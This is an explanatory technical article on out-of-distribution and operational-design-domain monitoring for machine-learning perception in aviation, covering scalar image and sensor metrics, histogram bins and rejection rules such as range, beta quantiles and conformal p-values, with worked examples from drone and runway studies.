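# Out-of-distribution monitoring with scalar metrics: checking a machine-learning system's inputs against its training data

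## What is out-of-distribution monitoring, and why compare inputs with the training data?

Out-of-distribution monitoring checks a machine-learning system's inputs while the system operates. A separate component compares each new input with the system's training data and rejects inputs that differ too much. This is necessary because engineers measure a system's accuracy on a limited sample of test data, and the measurement applies only to inputs of the same kind. The simplest form of monitoring reduces each input to one number, such as an image's brightness or the altitude from which the camera took it. The best-documented uses are in aviation, where authorities want evidence that a component will work before they let it fly.

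### Models, distributions and test results

A machine-learning model is a function from inputs to outputs that is learned from examples instead of written by a programmer. A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs closely match the known answers for a set of examples, called the training data. The weights then stay fixed, and engineers count the model's mistakes on a separate set of examples with known answers, called the test set.

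Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked with a model of this sort in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. A drone standing in for an air taxi carries a downward-facing camera, and a neural network marks the people in each image so that the drone doesn't start landing while someone is on the pad.

Some of the images such a camera could take are more likely than others. A probability distribution describes how likely each possible input is. For example, images from 30 m might be common, images from 80 m rare, and images taken at midnight absent. Data come from a distribution when each item is a separate random draw from it.

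A test result is an average over one such distribution, so the error rate can change when the distribution does. Suppose a detector makes errors on 5% of images from 30 m and on 60% of images from 80 m. If 90% of the test images come from 30 m and 10% from 80 m, the test gives an error rate of 10.5%. If those proportions are reversed in operation, the error rate is 54.5%, even though the model is unchanged and the test included both altitudes.

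Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, put the guarantee in a general form:

average error over the distribution < error measured during development + ε

The term ε allows for inputs that did not occur in development, and it shrinks towards zero as the data set grows. The inequality requires the development data and the operational inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. If the operational inputs come from a different distribution, the inequality gives no bound on the errors, however large the test set was.

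Cima and colleagues also retell a piece of folklore about a tank detector that relied solely on the time of day, which was correlated with the presence of a tank in its data. Such a detector would have scored very well on more photographs from the same collection, but it would have failed on tanks photographed at a different hour.

Engineers cannot simply count a perception model's mistakes during operation. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains that the right answer, such as whether there really is a person on the pad, is unavailable at that moment. The model is needed because engineers have no other way to get that answer in operation. They therefore look for indirect signs of trouble, such as disagreement with a second sensor or an input unlike those in the training data.

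### One number per input

Whole images are harder to compare with a training set than altitudes, which are easy to count. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and practically no image occurs twice, so counting how often each one appears is pointless.

In the method Torens and colleagues describe, engineers first choose a scalar metric, which is a single number that can be computed from an input or recorded along with it. They obtain this number for every training input and count how often each value occurs, which gives the training histogram. A monitor is a component that runs beside the model and accepts or rejects each input or prediction. In operation, it obtains the same number for each new input and compares it with the histogram. The monitor accepts the input if the value was common in training and rejects it if the value was very rare or never occurred.

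Altitude is a metric that the aircraft's sensors record alongside the image. It matters for the DLR detector because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up. If all the training images were taken between 20 and 50 m, the training data contains nothing comparable to an image taken at 80 m. Brightness is calculated from the image itself, as the average value of its pixels. A very low average suggests underexposure and a very high one overexposure, and either way, detail that the model relies on may be missing.

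Reducing an image to one number, such as altitude, discards nearly all its information, so Cima and colleagues are careful about what they conclude from it. If the altitudes in operation follow a different distribution from those in training, then the images do too. But two sets of images can have identical altitude distributions and little else in common, so a match is only mildly reassuring.

A mismatch in a single input is evidence, but not proof, that the input came from a different distribution. A flight at 49.9 m may be ordinary but uncommon. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) explains that outlier detection looks for inputs that differ markedly from the rest, and that such inputs can come from the tails of the training distribution even when the distribution hasn't changed. A histogram shows that a value is rare, but a person has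 to infer whether it came from another distribution.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Inputs can differ from the training data in form or in content. Covariate shift is a change in form, such as different light, blur or sensor noise, that leaves the meaning of the scene unchanged. On the last of its twelve test flights, the DLR team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens. The tape blurred the images, but the mannequins standing in for people were still in the scene, so the correct output for each image was the same as with a clean lens.

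Semantic shift is a change in content, where inputs show new kinds of object or scene. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs that receives a picture of an airplane, so no output it can give is correct. The shift would be less drastic if the DLR drone left its airfield, where the background is a fairly uniform surface, and streets, cars and houses came into view.

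Statisticians use "covariate shift" more strictly, to mean that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and correct output stays the same. The earlier example of the detector at 30 and 80 m fits this definition. Brightness and similar metrics are well suited to detecting covariate shift, whereas detecting semantic shift usually requires a method that can interpret what is in the image.

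### Three questions that people run together

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions and gives each its own type of monitor: whether the system is operating under the conditions its engineers designed it for, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model will be right. People often treat these as one question, which causes a good deal of confusion in the literature.

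The design conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). The idea began in the car industry and aviation adopted it later, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023). EASA's definition covers the operating parameters, their ranges and distributions, and any dependence between them. The DLR detector's ODD specified an altitude of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s, a camera angle within 10° of vertical and a set of permitted areas on the airfield. The team based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. The aircraft as a whole had wider limits, up to 100 m and 15 m/s.

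People write ODDs and can make mistakes in them. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a component for use during take-off whose specification stops at Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the speed of sound). Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed on take-off, so the specification either excludes them or contains a mistake that will show up in service. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which an input meets every written condition but should have been excluded, because the ODD omits a parameter that matters.

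Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are those that do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. OOD monitoring therefore compares inputs with a data set, whereas monitoring the operational design domain (ODD) compares them with a document. The same metric can serve for both checks. Torens and colleagues use altitude as their simplest example of the histogram method, but on their own drone they checked altitude against the fixed limits of the ODD and used the training distribution for brightness and other image properties. The two checks can disagree. If the training flights had all taken place near 25 m or near 45 m, an image from 35 m would be well within the ODD but would fall in an empty part of the histogram.

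Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues trained a network to mark the runway in images from an aircraft's landing approach, starting with a public collection of 12,212 synthetic training images. Only 7,868 of them, about 64%, matched the approach paths in their ODD, and they discarded the rest before training.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) equals the correct answer. Any other input is out-of-model-scope (OMS). The definition doesn't refer to training data, and scope is specific to each model, so two networks with the same training set share a training distribution but usually have different scopes. Nobody can compute the scope in operation, so OMS monitors check the model's internal values or outputs for signs of error.

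The three questions can have different answers for the same runway image, which can be inside the ODD and out-of-distribution while the model still marks the runway correctly. Dario and colleagues added light random noise to their test images, of the sort that a poor sensor might produce. The ODD requires the aircraft to be within the permitted approach path, in clear daylight, with the runway fully visible. It sets no condition on sensor noise, so an image that was inside the ODD stays inside it when noise is added. The noisy images no longer resemble the training images, and a monitor using brightness and three other image metrics rejected more than 99% of them. The network still marked the runway correctly on about 68% of the noisy images. Models also fail on some inputs that resemble their training data, and comparing inputs with that data will not reveal these failures.

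Dario and colleagues define OOD monitoring strictly. A monitor may use the input and any data recorded with it, but nothing from inside the model, because an odd internal value could come from an odd input or from the model's poor handling of a normal one. Many authors use "OOD" more broadly. Most detectors published under that name use the model's confidence or its internal features, so under the strict definition they are out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors. Li and colleagues object to such detectors for a related reason, because a cat-and-dog classifier can be very confident about an airplane. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, applies the term to inputs from categories absent in training, so a badly underexposed photograph of a cat would not count. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) places OOD detection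 on the output side, nearly the reverse of the strict definition, and calls an input out-of-model-scope when the model's internal representation lacks the features that its final stage relies on.

Better definitions would settle only part of this, because a distribution has no sharp edge. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs step by step and recorded a classifier's accuracy, which fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in the images determines at which step they left the training distribution, so somebody has to set a threshold. A histogram of brightness does not remove that choice, but it lets others inspect it.

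### Origins

Statisticians have worked for many decades on outlier detection, the closely related problem of novelty detection, and goodness-of-fit tests, which measure how well a sample agrees with a given distribution. Deep learning research on the subject began later. Li and colleagues date the modern line of work to 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a classifier's own confidence as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

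Monitoring with explicit, countable parameters entered aviation through two joint projects of EASA and Daedalean. The first ended in March 2020 with a report that EASA described as a first major step towards defining "learning assurance", its term for establishing that a trained model can be trusted. The report proposed that engineers could check data against the intended distribution either by listing the operating parameters and verifying how each one is distributed, or by building a more powerful but less transparent discriminator that learns the difference.

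The second project ran until May 2021. Its report, reissued in January 2024 with a new appendix on graphics processors, applied the idea to a camera system that looks for other aircraft. For that system, Cima and colleagues list altitude, speed, time of day and location as parameters to monitor, along with image properties such as brightness and contrast. The DLR team flew its drone in October 2022 with monitors for altitude, brightness and other parameters. Dario and colleagues later used the DLR team's four image metrics for their runway detector.

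## Which single numbers can summarise an input?

Monitors often combine sensor metrics, such as altitude, speed, camera angle and time of day, with image metrics, such as brightness, because each kind reveals changes that the other misses. When Dario and colleagues added blur, fog and noise to their runway images, the recorded position and attitude (the aircraft's orientation) stayed the same, so nobody could have detected the damage from those records. Image metrics can miss an aircraft's drift off its approach path, because its pictures may still be sharp and well lit.

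Sensor metrics also require recorded sensor data. An old photograph's brightness can be calculated from the image, but the camera's altitude is available only if someone recorded it. The runway images came with the aircraft's position, its attitude and an estimated time of day, but no information about weather or lighting, so the ODD monitor could not check the requirement for clear daylight.

### Metrics from other sensors

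Altitude looks like the simplest metric of all, but it depends on where the measurement starts. The satellite-navigation system on the DLR drone gives altitude above the WGS-84 ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical surface that approximates the shape of the Earth and takes no account of hills. Torens and colleagues therefore load a terrain map of the flight area, look up the elevation of the ground at the drone's position and subtract it:

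height above ground = altitude above the ellipsoid − terrain elevation

If the drone holds a satellite altitude of 230 m while the ground beneath it rises from 190 to 215 m, its height above ground falls from 40 to 15 m. That is outside the ODD's range of 20 to 50 m, even though the satellite altitude hasn't changed.

The subtraction works only if both heights are measured from the same surface. Many terrain maps give elevations above mean sea level, which in Germany lies roughly 35 to 50 m above the ellipsoid. An engineer who mixed heights from the two surfaces would make an error larger than the permitted range, which is 30 m wide.

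Height above ground matters because it determines how many pixels a person covers. If the camera points straight down, the length of ground that one pixel covers (the ground sample distance) is proportional to the height. A person's length and width in pixels are therefore each inversely proportional to the height, and the number of pixels they cover is inversely proportional to its square. Someone who covers 400 pixels from 20 m covers 64 from 50 m and 25 from 80 m. Flying too low is also a problem, because people then look bigger than they did in the training images.

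These figures hold for one camera. The DLR team replaced a Raspberry Pi camera with an industrial one for its 2022 flights, and a person photographed from 40 m may not cover the same number of pixels in images from the two cameras. A histogram of altitudes would not show the difference. When training images come from several cameras, ground sample distance is probably the better metric.

The camera angle matters too. On two of their flights, the team tilted the camera by 45°. From a height of 40 m, the ground at the centre of the image is then about 57 m away (40 divided by the cosine of 45°). Objects there look about as small as they would from 57 m directly overhead, even though the altitude is well within the ODD. People also appear partly from the side. At 10°, the ODD's limit, the distance grows by only 1.5%. Some variation in angle is unavoidable even with a fixed camera, because the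 drone tilts when it accelerates or brakes.

Speed is a stand-in for motion blur, which also depends on the exposure time and the height. A drone flying at 10 m/s moves 2 cm during a two-millisecond exposure. If a pixel covers 1 cm of ground from 20 m, that movement smears each point over two pixels. From 40 m, it would smear each point over only one. The DLR team based its range of 0 to 10 m/s on the speeds at which its drones regularly fly and the clear images from the first tests, not on a calculation like this one.

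Time of day only loosely indicates how light it is. In Germany, 18:00 is full daylight in June and dark in December, so the height of the sun above the horizon would be a more direct metric. Clock time also wraps around, so an ordinary histogram puts 23:59 and 00:01 at opposite ends even though they are two minutes apart.

Some conditions are easy to write down but hard to measure. Torens, Gupta and colleagues built software that turns a written operational design domain (ODD) into an automatic monitor, and tested it on flight logs (*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*). An engineer has to link each ODD parameter, such as "flight altitude", to the log data, because the log may not contain it in that form. The paper also discusses a language for writing ODDs that can specify a cobblestone road, which a sensor might struggle to tell from concrete.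 Light rain is easier to measure because the same language can define it by a rule, such as a droplet size and a rain rate that are both below set limits.

### Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

In an ordinary greyscale image, each pixel is an 8-bit number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour pixel has three such numbers, for red, green and blue. Torens and colleagues calculate four metrics from these numbers and scale each to lie between 0 and 1.

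Brightness is the average of all pixels after conversion to greyscale, divided by 255.

Saturation measures how strong the colours are. The software converts the image to the hue, saturation and value (HSV) colour space, averages the saturation channel and divides by 255. A pixel's saturation is the difference between its largest and smallest colour values divided by the largest, so a pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 100 has a saturation of 0.5, and a grey pixel has a saturation of 0. Low saturation can be a sign of haze, which washes out features that the network might use.

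Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 grey levels. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, then

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i), summed over i = 0 to 255

with unused levels counting as zero. Entropy is 0 when every pixel has the same value. It reaches its maximum when all 256 levels are equally common, so that each p(i) is 1/256 and H = −log₂(1/256) = 8 bits. The DLR team divides H by this maximum.

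The edge metric is the share of pixels at which the grey level changes abruptly. To find these pixels, the software applies a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours in a 3×3 square, and counts those where the result is 25 or more. The most common version of the filter adds up the grey levels of the pixels above, below, left and right, then subtracts four times the grey level of the middle pixel, so the result is 0 in an area of uniform grey.

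A tiny image of four identical rows is enough to try this out:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84 | 120 | 200 |
| 80 | 84 | 120 | 200 |
| 80 | 84 | 120 | 200 |
| 80 | 84 | 120 | 200 |

The average is (80 + 84 + 120 + 200) / 4 = 121, so the brightness is 121/255, or about 0.47. Each of the four grey levels accounts for a quarter of the pixels, so the entropy is −4 × ¼ × log₂(¼) = 2 bits, or 0.25 after division by 8. For a pixel of value 120 in one of the middle rows, the Laplace filter gives 84 + 200 + 120 + 120 − 4 × 120 = 44, which is above 25, so the pixel counts as an edge.

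What counts as an edge under the cut-off of 25 depends on the filter's weights, but Torens and colleagues specify only its size. With the common version of the filter, a step of 10 grey levels between two flat areas gives a result of 10 and doesn't count as an edge. OpenCV, the image-processing library that the DLR team used to run its network, has different weights for a Laplace filter of size 3, so the same step gives 40 and does count. Anyone who copies the metric has to use the same filter for the training images and in operation.

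Entropy is on the list as a substitute for contrast, which has no standard definition. The DLR team reasons that low contrast leads to low entropy. This is true when the contrast is very low. If all the pixels lie within a band of 16 grey levels, the entropy cannot exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits, half the maximum. But low entropy does not imply low contrast. An image with half its pixels black and half white has the strongest possible contrast but an entropy of only 1 bit.

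### Contrast, texture and another definition of brightness

Cima and colleagues call measurements of this kind image quality metrics and include contrast among them. They define contrast as the standard deviation of the grey levels, which is the typical distance of a pixel from the average. It is about 48 for the tiny image above and 127.5 for the half-black, half-white image. Both underexposed and overexposed images can have very low contrast, because most of their pixels are close to one end of the scale, so brightness is needed to tell them apart.

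They also define brightness differently from the DLR team. They average the value channel of the HSV colour space, where a pixel's value is the largest of its three colour numbers. Conversion to greyscale normally uses a weighted average instead, with about 59% of the weight on green, 30% on red and 11% on blue. The two definitions agree on a grey pixel, so they would give nearly the same result on images of concrete. For a sky-blue pixel with red 90, green 150 and blue 230, the value is 230 and the grey level is about 141, or 0.90 and 0.55 on a scale of 0 to 1. Images from a camera used to detect other aircraft contain a lot of sky, so a training histogram built with one definition would be useless for checking inputs measured with the other.

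None of the metrics so far, apart from edges, depends on how the pixels are arranged. Shuffling all the pixels of an image at random leaves its brightness, saturation, contrast and entropy exactly as they were. For texture, Cima and colleagues suggest the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often each pair of grey levels occurs side by side. Let P(i, j) be the share of horizontally neighbouring pairs in which the left pixel has level i and the right pixel has level j. The report names three metrics that engineers can derive from the table, and their usual definitions are:

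uniformity = Σ P(i, j)²

homogeneity = Σ P(i, j) / (1 + |i − j|)

correlation = Σ (i − μ₁)(j − μ₂) P(i, j) / (σ₁σ₂)

μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the left pixels, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the right pixels. Uniformity is high when a few pairs account for most of the image, homogeneity is high when neighbours have similar grey levels, and correlation is high when bright pixels tend to have bright neighbours. Some software squares the difference between i and j in the formula for homogeneity.

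Two small black-and-white images illustrate what the table adds. Each has 4 by 4 pixels, half of them black. In one, the left half is black and the right half is white. The other is a checkerboard. Their brightness, contrast and entropy are identical. If black is level 0 and white is level 1, the co-occurrence metrics are:

| | Two halves | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | 0.33 | 0.50 |
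| Homogeneity | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.50 | −1.00 |

The results depend on which neighbours the engineer pairs up. With diagonal neighbours, every pair in the checkerboard would match and the correlation would be 1.

### Measuring parts of an image

An average over a whole image can conceal a problem in one corner. Suppose the software divides an image into 64 equal cells, each with an average brightness of 0.47 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If glare from the sun turns one cell completely white, any aircraft in that part of the sky disappears from the picture. The cell's brightness rises to 1, but the average for the whole image rises only to 0.48, which would not seem unusual.

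Cima and colleagues recommend such local metrics for their own system, which looks for other aircraft. A distant aircraft occupies a small part of the image, and nobody knows in advance which part. Whether the system can detect it depends on how much it contrasts with the background immediately behind it. A black helicopter, for example, is harder to make out against a black background than against a bright one. A local metric could identify regions where the system might miss a target even though the image as a whole is within its normal range, but it would not prove that the system fails there. Cima and colleagues show one image with high contrast and brightness and another with low values of both, and their system found the aircraft in each.

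Local metrics produce many numbers per image, in this case 64. Engineers can reduce them to a single number by keeping only the most extreme value, such as the highest cell brightness or the lowest cell contrast. A patch of clear blue sky has very little contrast, so the lowest contrast in an image will often be close to zero even in normal conditions. The highest brightness is better for detecting glare, though white clouds also raise it.

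### Why correcting a dark image does not make it normal

Engineers often normalise images before passing them to a network, for example by scaling every image to the same average brightness. A brightness monitor can still be useful in this case. Cima and colleagues warn that an image which was out of range before normalisation still differs from the training images afterwards, but in another property, which the monitor may not track.

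The tiny image from earlier shows how this happens. Suppose the camera photographs the same scene with one-fortieth of the light. Pixels can only hold whole numbers, so 80, 84, 120 and 200 become 2, 2, 3 and 5. The software then multiplies these values by 40 to restore the brightness.

| | Good light | Dark | Dark, multiplied by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey levels in each row | 80, 84, 120, 200 | 2, 2, 3, 5 | 80, 80, 120, 200 |
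| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Contrast | 48 | 1.2 | 49 |
| Entropy | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

After the correction, brightness and contrast look normal, but entropy does not, because the picture recorded 80 and 84 as the same value and multiplication cannot separate them again. If 84 had been a person in a grey coat and 80 the background, the person would not be visible in the corrected picture.

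Multiplication also amplifies noise. Dark images contain small random errors from the camera sensor, and an error of one grey level in a single pixel becomes an error of 40. The Laplace filter returns 4 for such a pixel before the correction and 160 afterwards, so noise that was far below the cut-off now counts as an edge. A monitor that used only brightness and contrast would accept the corrected image.

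The simplest remedy is to calculate the metrics before normalising. Engineers can also use the correction factor as a metric. If the training images needed factors between 0.8 and 1.5, a factor of 40 would be highly unusual. Cameras with automatic exposure make a similar correction before the image reaches the computer. In poor light, they lengthen the exposure or amplify the signal, which keeps brightness steady but increases blur and noise. Exposure time and amplification are therefore worth recording as sensor metrics.

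### How to choose the metrics

The DLR team chose its image metrics by interviewing experts on environment perception. The team was concerned about low contrast, blur, underexposure, overexposure and noise from a damaged camera sensor, and Torens and colleagues link most of the metrics to one of these problems or to haze. Experts can overlook a useful metric, however, and the omission may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. On the flight with tape over the lens, only the edge metric clearly differed from its values on the other flights. Without it, the other three metrics would have been of little use for detecting the blur.

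Cima and colleagues acknowledge that human bias affects any list of explicit parameters and that such a list must be fairly short. They recommend identifying which image properties can vary in operation, deciding which ranges are acceptable and how values should be distributed within them, and finding out how each property affects the system's task. The next step is to make sure that the training and test data cover those ranges. They cite a medical example in which Google and its partners introduced a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease into clinics and reported changes in image conditions among the problems.

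Finding out how a property affects the task requires an experiment. One approach is to vary a single property, such as brightness, in test images with known answers and record the model's error rate at each step. If the error rate hardly changes over the range expected in operation, a monitor for that property will mostly produce false alarms. This approach works for properties engineers already have in mind, but it does not suggest new ones.

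Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger (2025), one of whom co-authored the drone study, address the problem that it is unclear which properties of a camera image a monitor should check. Their paper, *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection for Monitoring*, describes a process for deriving a set of suitable low-level properties, meaning properties of the pixels rather than of the objects in the scene. A monitor that used the selected properties made a deep-learning component safer by filtering out images that violated the ODD or were out-of-model-scope (OMS).

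Those two aims can favour different metrics. A metric has to change with the operating conditions to detect ODD violations, and with the model's mistakes to detect OMS images. Under the heaviest fog that Dario and colleagues simulated, their monitor used the four DLR metrics and rejected about 95% of the runway images, which is very good if the ODD excludes fog. But the network still marked the runway correctly on about 71% of those images, so the same metrics were poor predictors of its mistakes. Engineers need to decide which they want to detect before they compare metrics.

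Selecting metrics for the ODD requires images labelled with the conditions, such as clear or foggy, while selecting them for OMS requires images with known correct answers and the model's output for each one. The OMS selection must also be repeated when the model changes. In both cases, someone who tries hundreds of candidate metrics on a few dozen bad images will probably find several that match by coincidence, so the final selection should be tested on images that were not used to make it.

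A simple formula may not work well enough for some conditions. Fog, for example, lowers an image's contrast and saturation, but both are also low in images of a grey runway on an overcast day. Engineers can then train a second model to recognise the condition and use its output as the metric. In *Domain Transfer of ODD Monitoring from Aviation to Automotive*, Jünger, Torens and colleagues (2025) adapted an image-based fog classifier from drones to cars by retraining it on new images from the CARLA driving simulator, with different fog intensities and surroundings. It worked in the new setting. A classifier like this is less transparent than an average of pixel values, and its output can also be wrong on images unlike its own training data.

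## How does the training histogram become a rule for accepting or rejecting an input?

Engineers turn a training histogram into a monitor by deciding how rare a value must be for the monitor to reject it. They divide the metric's scale into intervals called bins and count the training images in each. They then choose a cut-off, the smallest share of the training images that a bin must hold for the monitor to accept values in it.

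Suppose a drone's training set has 1,000 images, all taken between 20 and 50 m, and the engineers use bins 5 m wide:

| Altitude | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 m | 60 | 6% |
| 25–30 m | 140 | 14% |
| 30–35 m | 240 | 24% |
| 35–40 m | 280 | 28% |
| 40–45 m | 190 | 19% |
| 45–50 m | 90 | 9% |

The cut-off is 1%, so the monitor rejects an input if its bin holds fewer than 10 training images. A new image from 33 m falls in a bin with 240 images, and the monitor accepts it. An image from 21 m is less typical, but its bin still holds 60, so the monitor accepts that too. An image from 62 m falls outside all the bins, so its count is zero and the monitor rejects it.

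With a 10% cut-off, the monitor would also reject the image from 21 m. It would reject every image in the lowest and highest bins, which together hold 15% of the training images.

The histogram function in the Python library NumPy ignores values outside its range, so the monitor's own code has to assign a count of zero to an out-of-range altitude such as 62 m. An image from exactly 30 m lies on the edge between two bins. In *Histograms*, an online guide to estimating distributions, each bin includes its lower edge and excludes its upper one. Either convention works if the monitor uses the same one in training and operation.

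### How wide should the bins be?

Very wide bins can hide a range of altitudes with no training images, while very narrow ones leave some bins empty by chance. Freedman and Diaconis (1981), in *On the histogram as a density estimator*, gave their names to a standard rule for the width h:

h = 2 · IQR / n^(1/3)

Here n is the number of values and IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the interval containing the middle half of them. In the example, a quarter of the images come from below about 31.0 m and a quarter from above about 40.8 m, so the IQR is about 9.8 m. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, which gives a bin width of about 2 m, or 15 bins instead of six. With eight times as many images, the bins would be half as wide.

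The rule is a sensible starting point, but it is designed to describe the whole distribution accurately. A monitor depends mostly on the sparse parts, where counts are unreliable. A bin with a true share of 1.2% would hold 12 of 1,000 images on average, but in about a quarter of such data sets it would hold fewer than 10, and the monitor would reject every input in that bin. Wider bins at the two ends reduce this problem.

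The rule also fails when many values are the same. If the middle half of the images, ranked by altitude, were all taken from a drone at 40 m, the IQR and the bin width are both zero.

The same cut-off is stricter when the bins are narrower. A 2 m bin holds roughly two-fifths as many images as a 5 m bin in the same place, so a 1% cut-off for 5 m bins should be lowered to 0.4% for 2 m bins to be equally strict.

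### Four rules for rejecting a value

Rejecting sparse bins is one of several options. A simpler one is the range rule, which accepts every value between the smallest and the largest in the training data. If those limits are 20.4 m and 49.8 m, the rule accepts 21 m and 33 m and rejects 62 m.

The range rule's false alarm rate, meaning the share of in-distribution inputs that it rejects, follows from a short counting argument. Take n training values and one new value, with no ties. Assume the n + 1 values are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution always meet this condition. Each value then has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of being the largest, and the same chance of being the smallest. The probability that the new value falls outside the range of the others is therefore

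2 / (n + 1)

For 1,000 training images, this is 0.2%. The shape of the distribution makes no difference.

However, a single faulty record can make the range rule far too permissive. If the log mistakenly gives one image an altitude of 120 m, the monitor will accept everything up to 120 m, including the image from 62 m. The sparse-bin rule is less affected, because a bin with one image is still below the cut-off. Engineers using the range rule also can't choose the false alarm rate, which depends only on n. With a million training images, the rate would be about 0.0002%, and the monitor would accept almost any value less extreme than the most extreme one recorded.

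Torens and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the training values instead. They use a beta distribution, which is defined between 0 and 1 like their image metrics. Its height at x is proportional to

x^(a − 1) · (1 − x)^(b − 1)

where the numbers a and b determine the shape. The team finds the beta distribution that matches the training data and then picks a quantile, a value with a given share of the distribution below it, beyond which they consider the data too sparse to trust the network. They describe the cut-off as a trade-off, because rejecting more images should improve the network's results on the rest but leaves the operator without a detection more often.

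The same method works for altitude if every value is first divided by 100 m. In the example, a curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the data (about 35.9 m and 6.7 m) has parameters a ≈ 18 and b ≈ 32. Cutting off 0.5% at each end leaves a range of roughly 20 to 54 m. The monitor would therefore accept an image from 52 m, although no training image came from above 50 m.

That may be reasonable, since the absence of images just above 50 m could be chance. But it relies on the curve having the right shape. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) proves that an operator can limit the number of alerts by setting a cut-off on any fitted distribution, but warns that the limit fails if the real data follow a different one. A poor fit does the most damage in the tails, where engineers also have the least data to check it.

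Conformal p-values avoid the assumption about shape. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with any score s(x) that is lower for more unusual inputs. They calculate it for n in-distribution examples that had no part in constructing the score, called the calibration set. The p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples with a score ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1)

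The monitor rejects the input if p(x) is at most ε, the false alarm rate the engineers will accept. As with the range rule, if the new input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance of a rank in the lowest 1% is at most 1%.

For the altitude example, a natural score is the number of training images in the input's bin. Suppose the calibration set has 999 further images, with 60, 140, 240, 280, 189 and 90 in the six bins. An image from 33 m scores 240. The 719 calibration images outside the 35–40 m bin score the same or less, so the p-value is (719 + 1)/1,000 = 0.72. An image from 21 m has a p-value of 61/1,000 = 0.061, and one from 62 m has a p-value of 1/1,000 = 0.001. With ε at 1%, the monitor rejects only the image from 62 m.

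With n calibration examples, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a small calibration set cannot support a very low false alarm rate. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the minimum size for a false alarm rate of ε as 1/ε − 1, which is 99 examples for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

They used the method to set the threshold for a score of how close an input is to recorded data, and tested it on artificial data whose true boundary they knew. For targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the observed false alarm rates were 0.63–1.10%, 4.93–5.23% and 9.85–10.35%. Rounding can make the rate lower than the target. With 250 calibration examples, their smallest set, a target of 1% allows the monitor to reject only the two lowest of 251 ranks, or 0.8%. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*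 (2025) gives this rounded-down figure as a lower bound on the false alarm rate and the target as the upper bound, assuming no ties.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A random number used as the score would have the same false alarm rate, but it would flag out-of-distribution inputs no more often than in-distribution ones.

### A gap in the middle

The four rules agree on all three altitudes in the example because its histogram has a single peak. Now suppose the drone had made its training flights at two heights, with these counts:

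| Altitude | Training images |
|---|---|
| 20–25 m | 230 |
| 25–30 m | 270 |
| 30–35 m | 0 |
| 35–40 m | 0 |
| 40–45 m | 260 |
| 45–50 m | 240 |

An image from 33 m was among the most ordinary inputs before, but now falls in a gap with no training images. The range rule accepts it because it lies between the smallest and largest training values, but the sparse-bin rule rejects it.

The beta distribution does worst here. It can have two peaks only if they are at 0 and 1, so the fitted curve has a single peak, at about 33.5 m. According to the curve, an altitude that never occurred in training is therefore close to the most typical one. The curve is also much wider than before because it covers both groups. With 0.5% cut off at each end, the monitor accepts anything from about 12 to 63 m, including the image from 62 m.

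| Rule | 33 m, one peak | 33 m, two peaks | 62 m, one peak | 62 m, two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Sparse bins | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Beta quantiles | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Conformal, bin count as score | accept | reject | reject | reject |

The conformal rule rejects altitudes in the gap only because its score is the bin count. If the score were based on distance from the average altitude, 33 m would get one of the best scores. Conformal p-values provide a false alarm rate for any score the engineers choose, but they don't make a bad score better.

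Christensen and colleagues found that such a gap mattered in data from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They removed all records in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They then drew the tightest convex boundary around the remaining records, which extends the range rule to several measurements at once. This boundary accepted 54.7% of held-out points from the removed region. Their method, which follows the recorded points more closely, accepted 4.2%.

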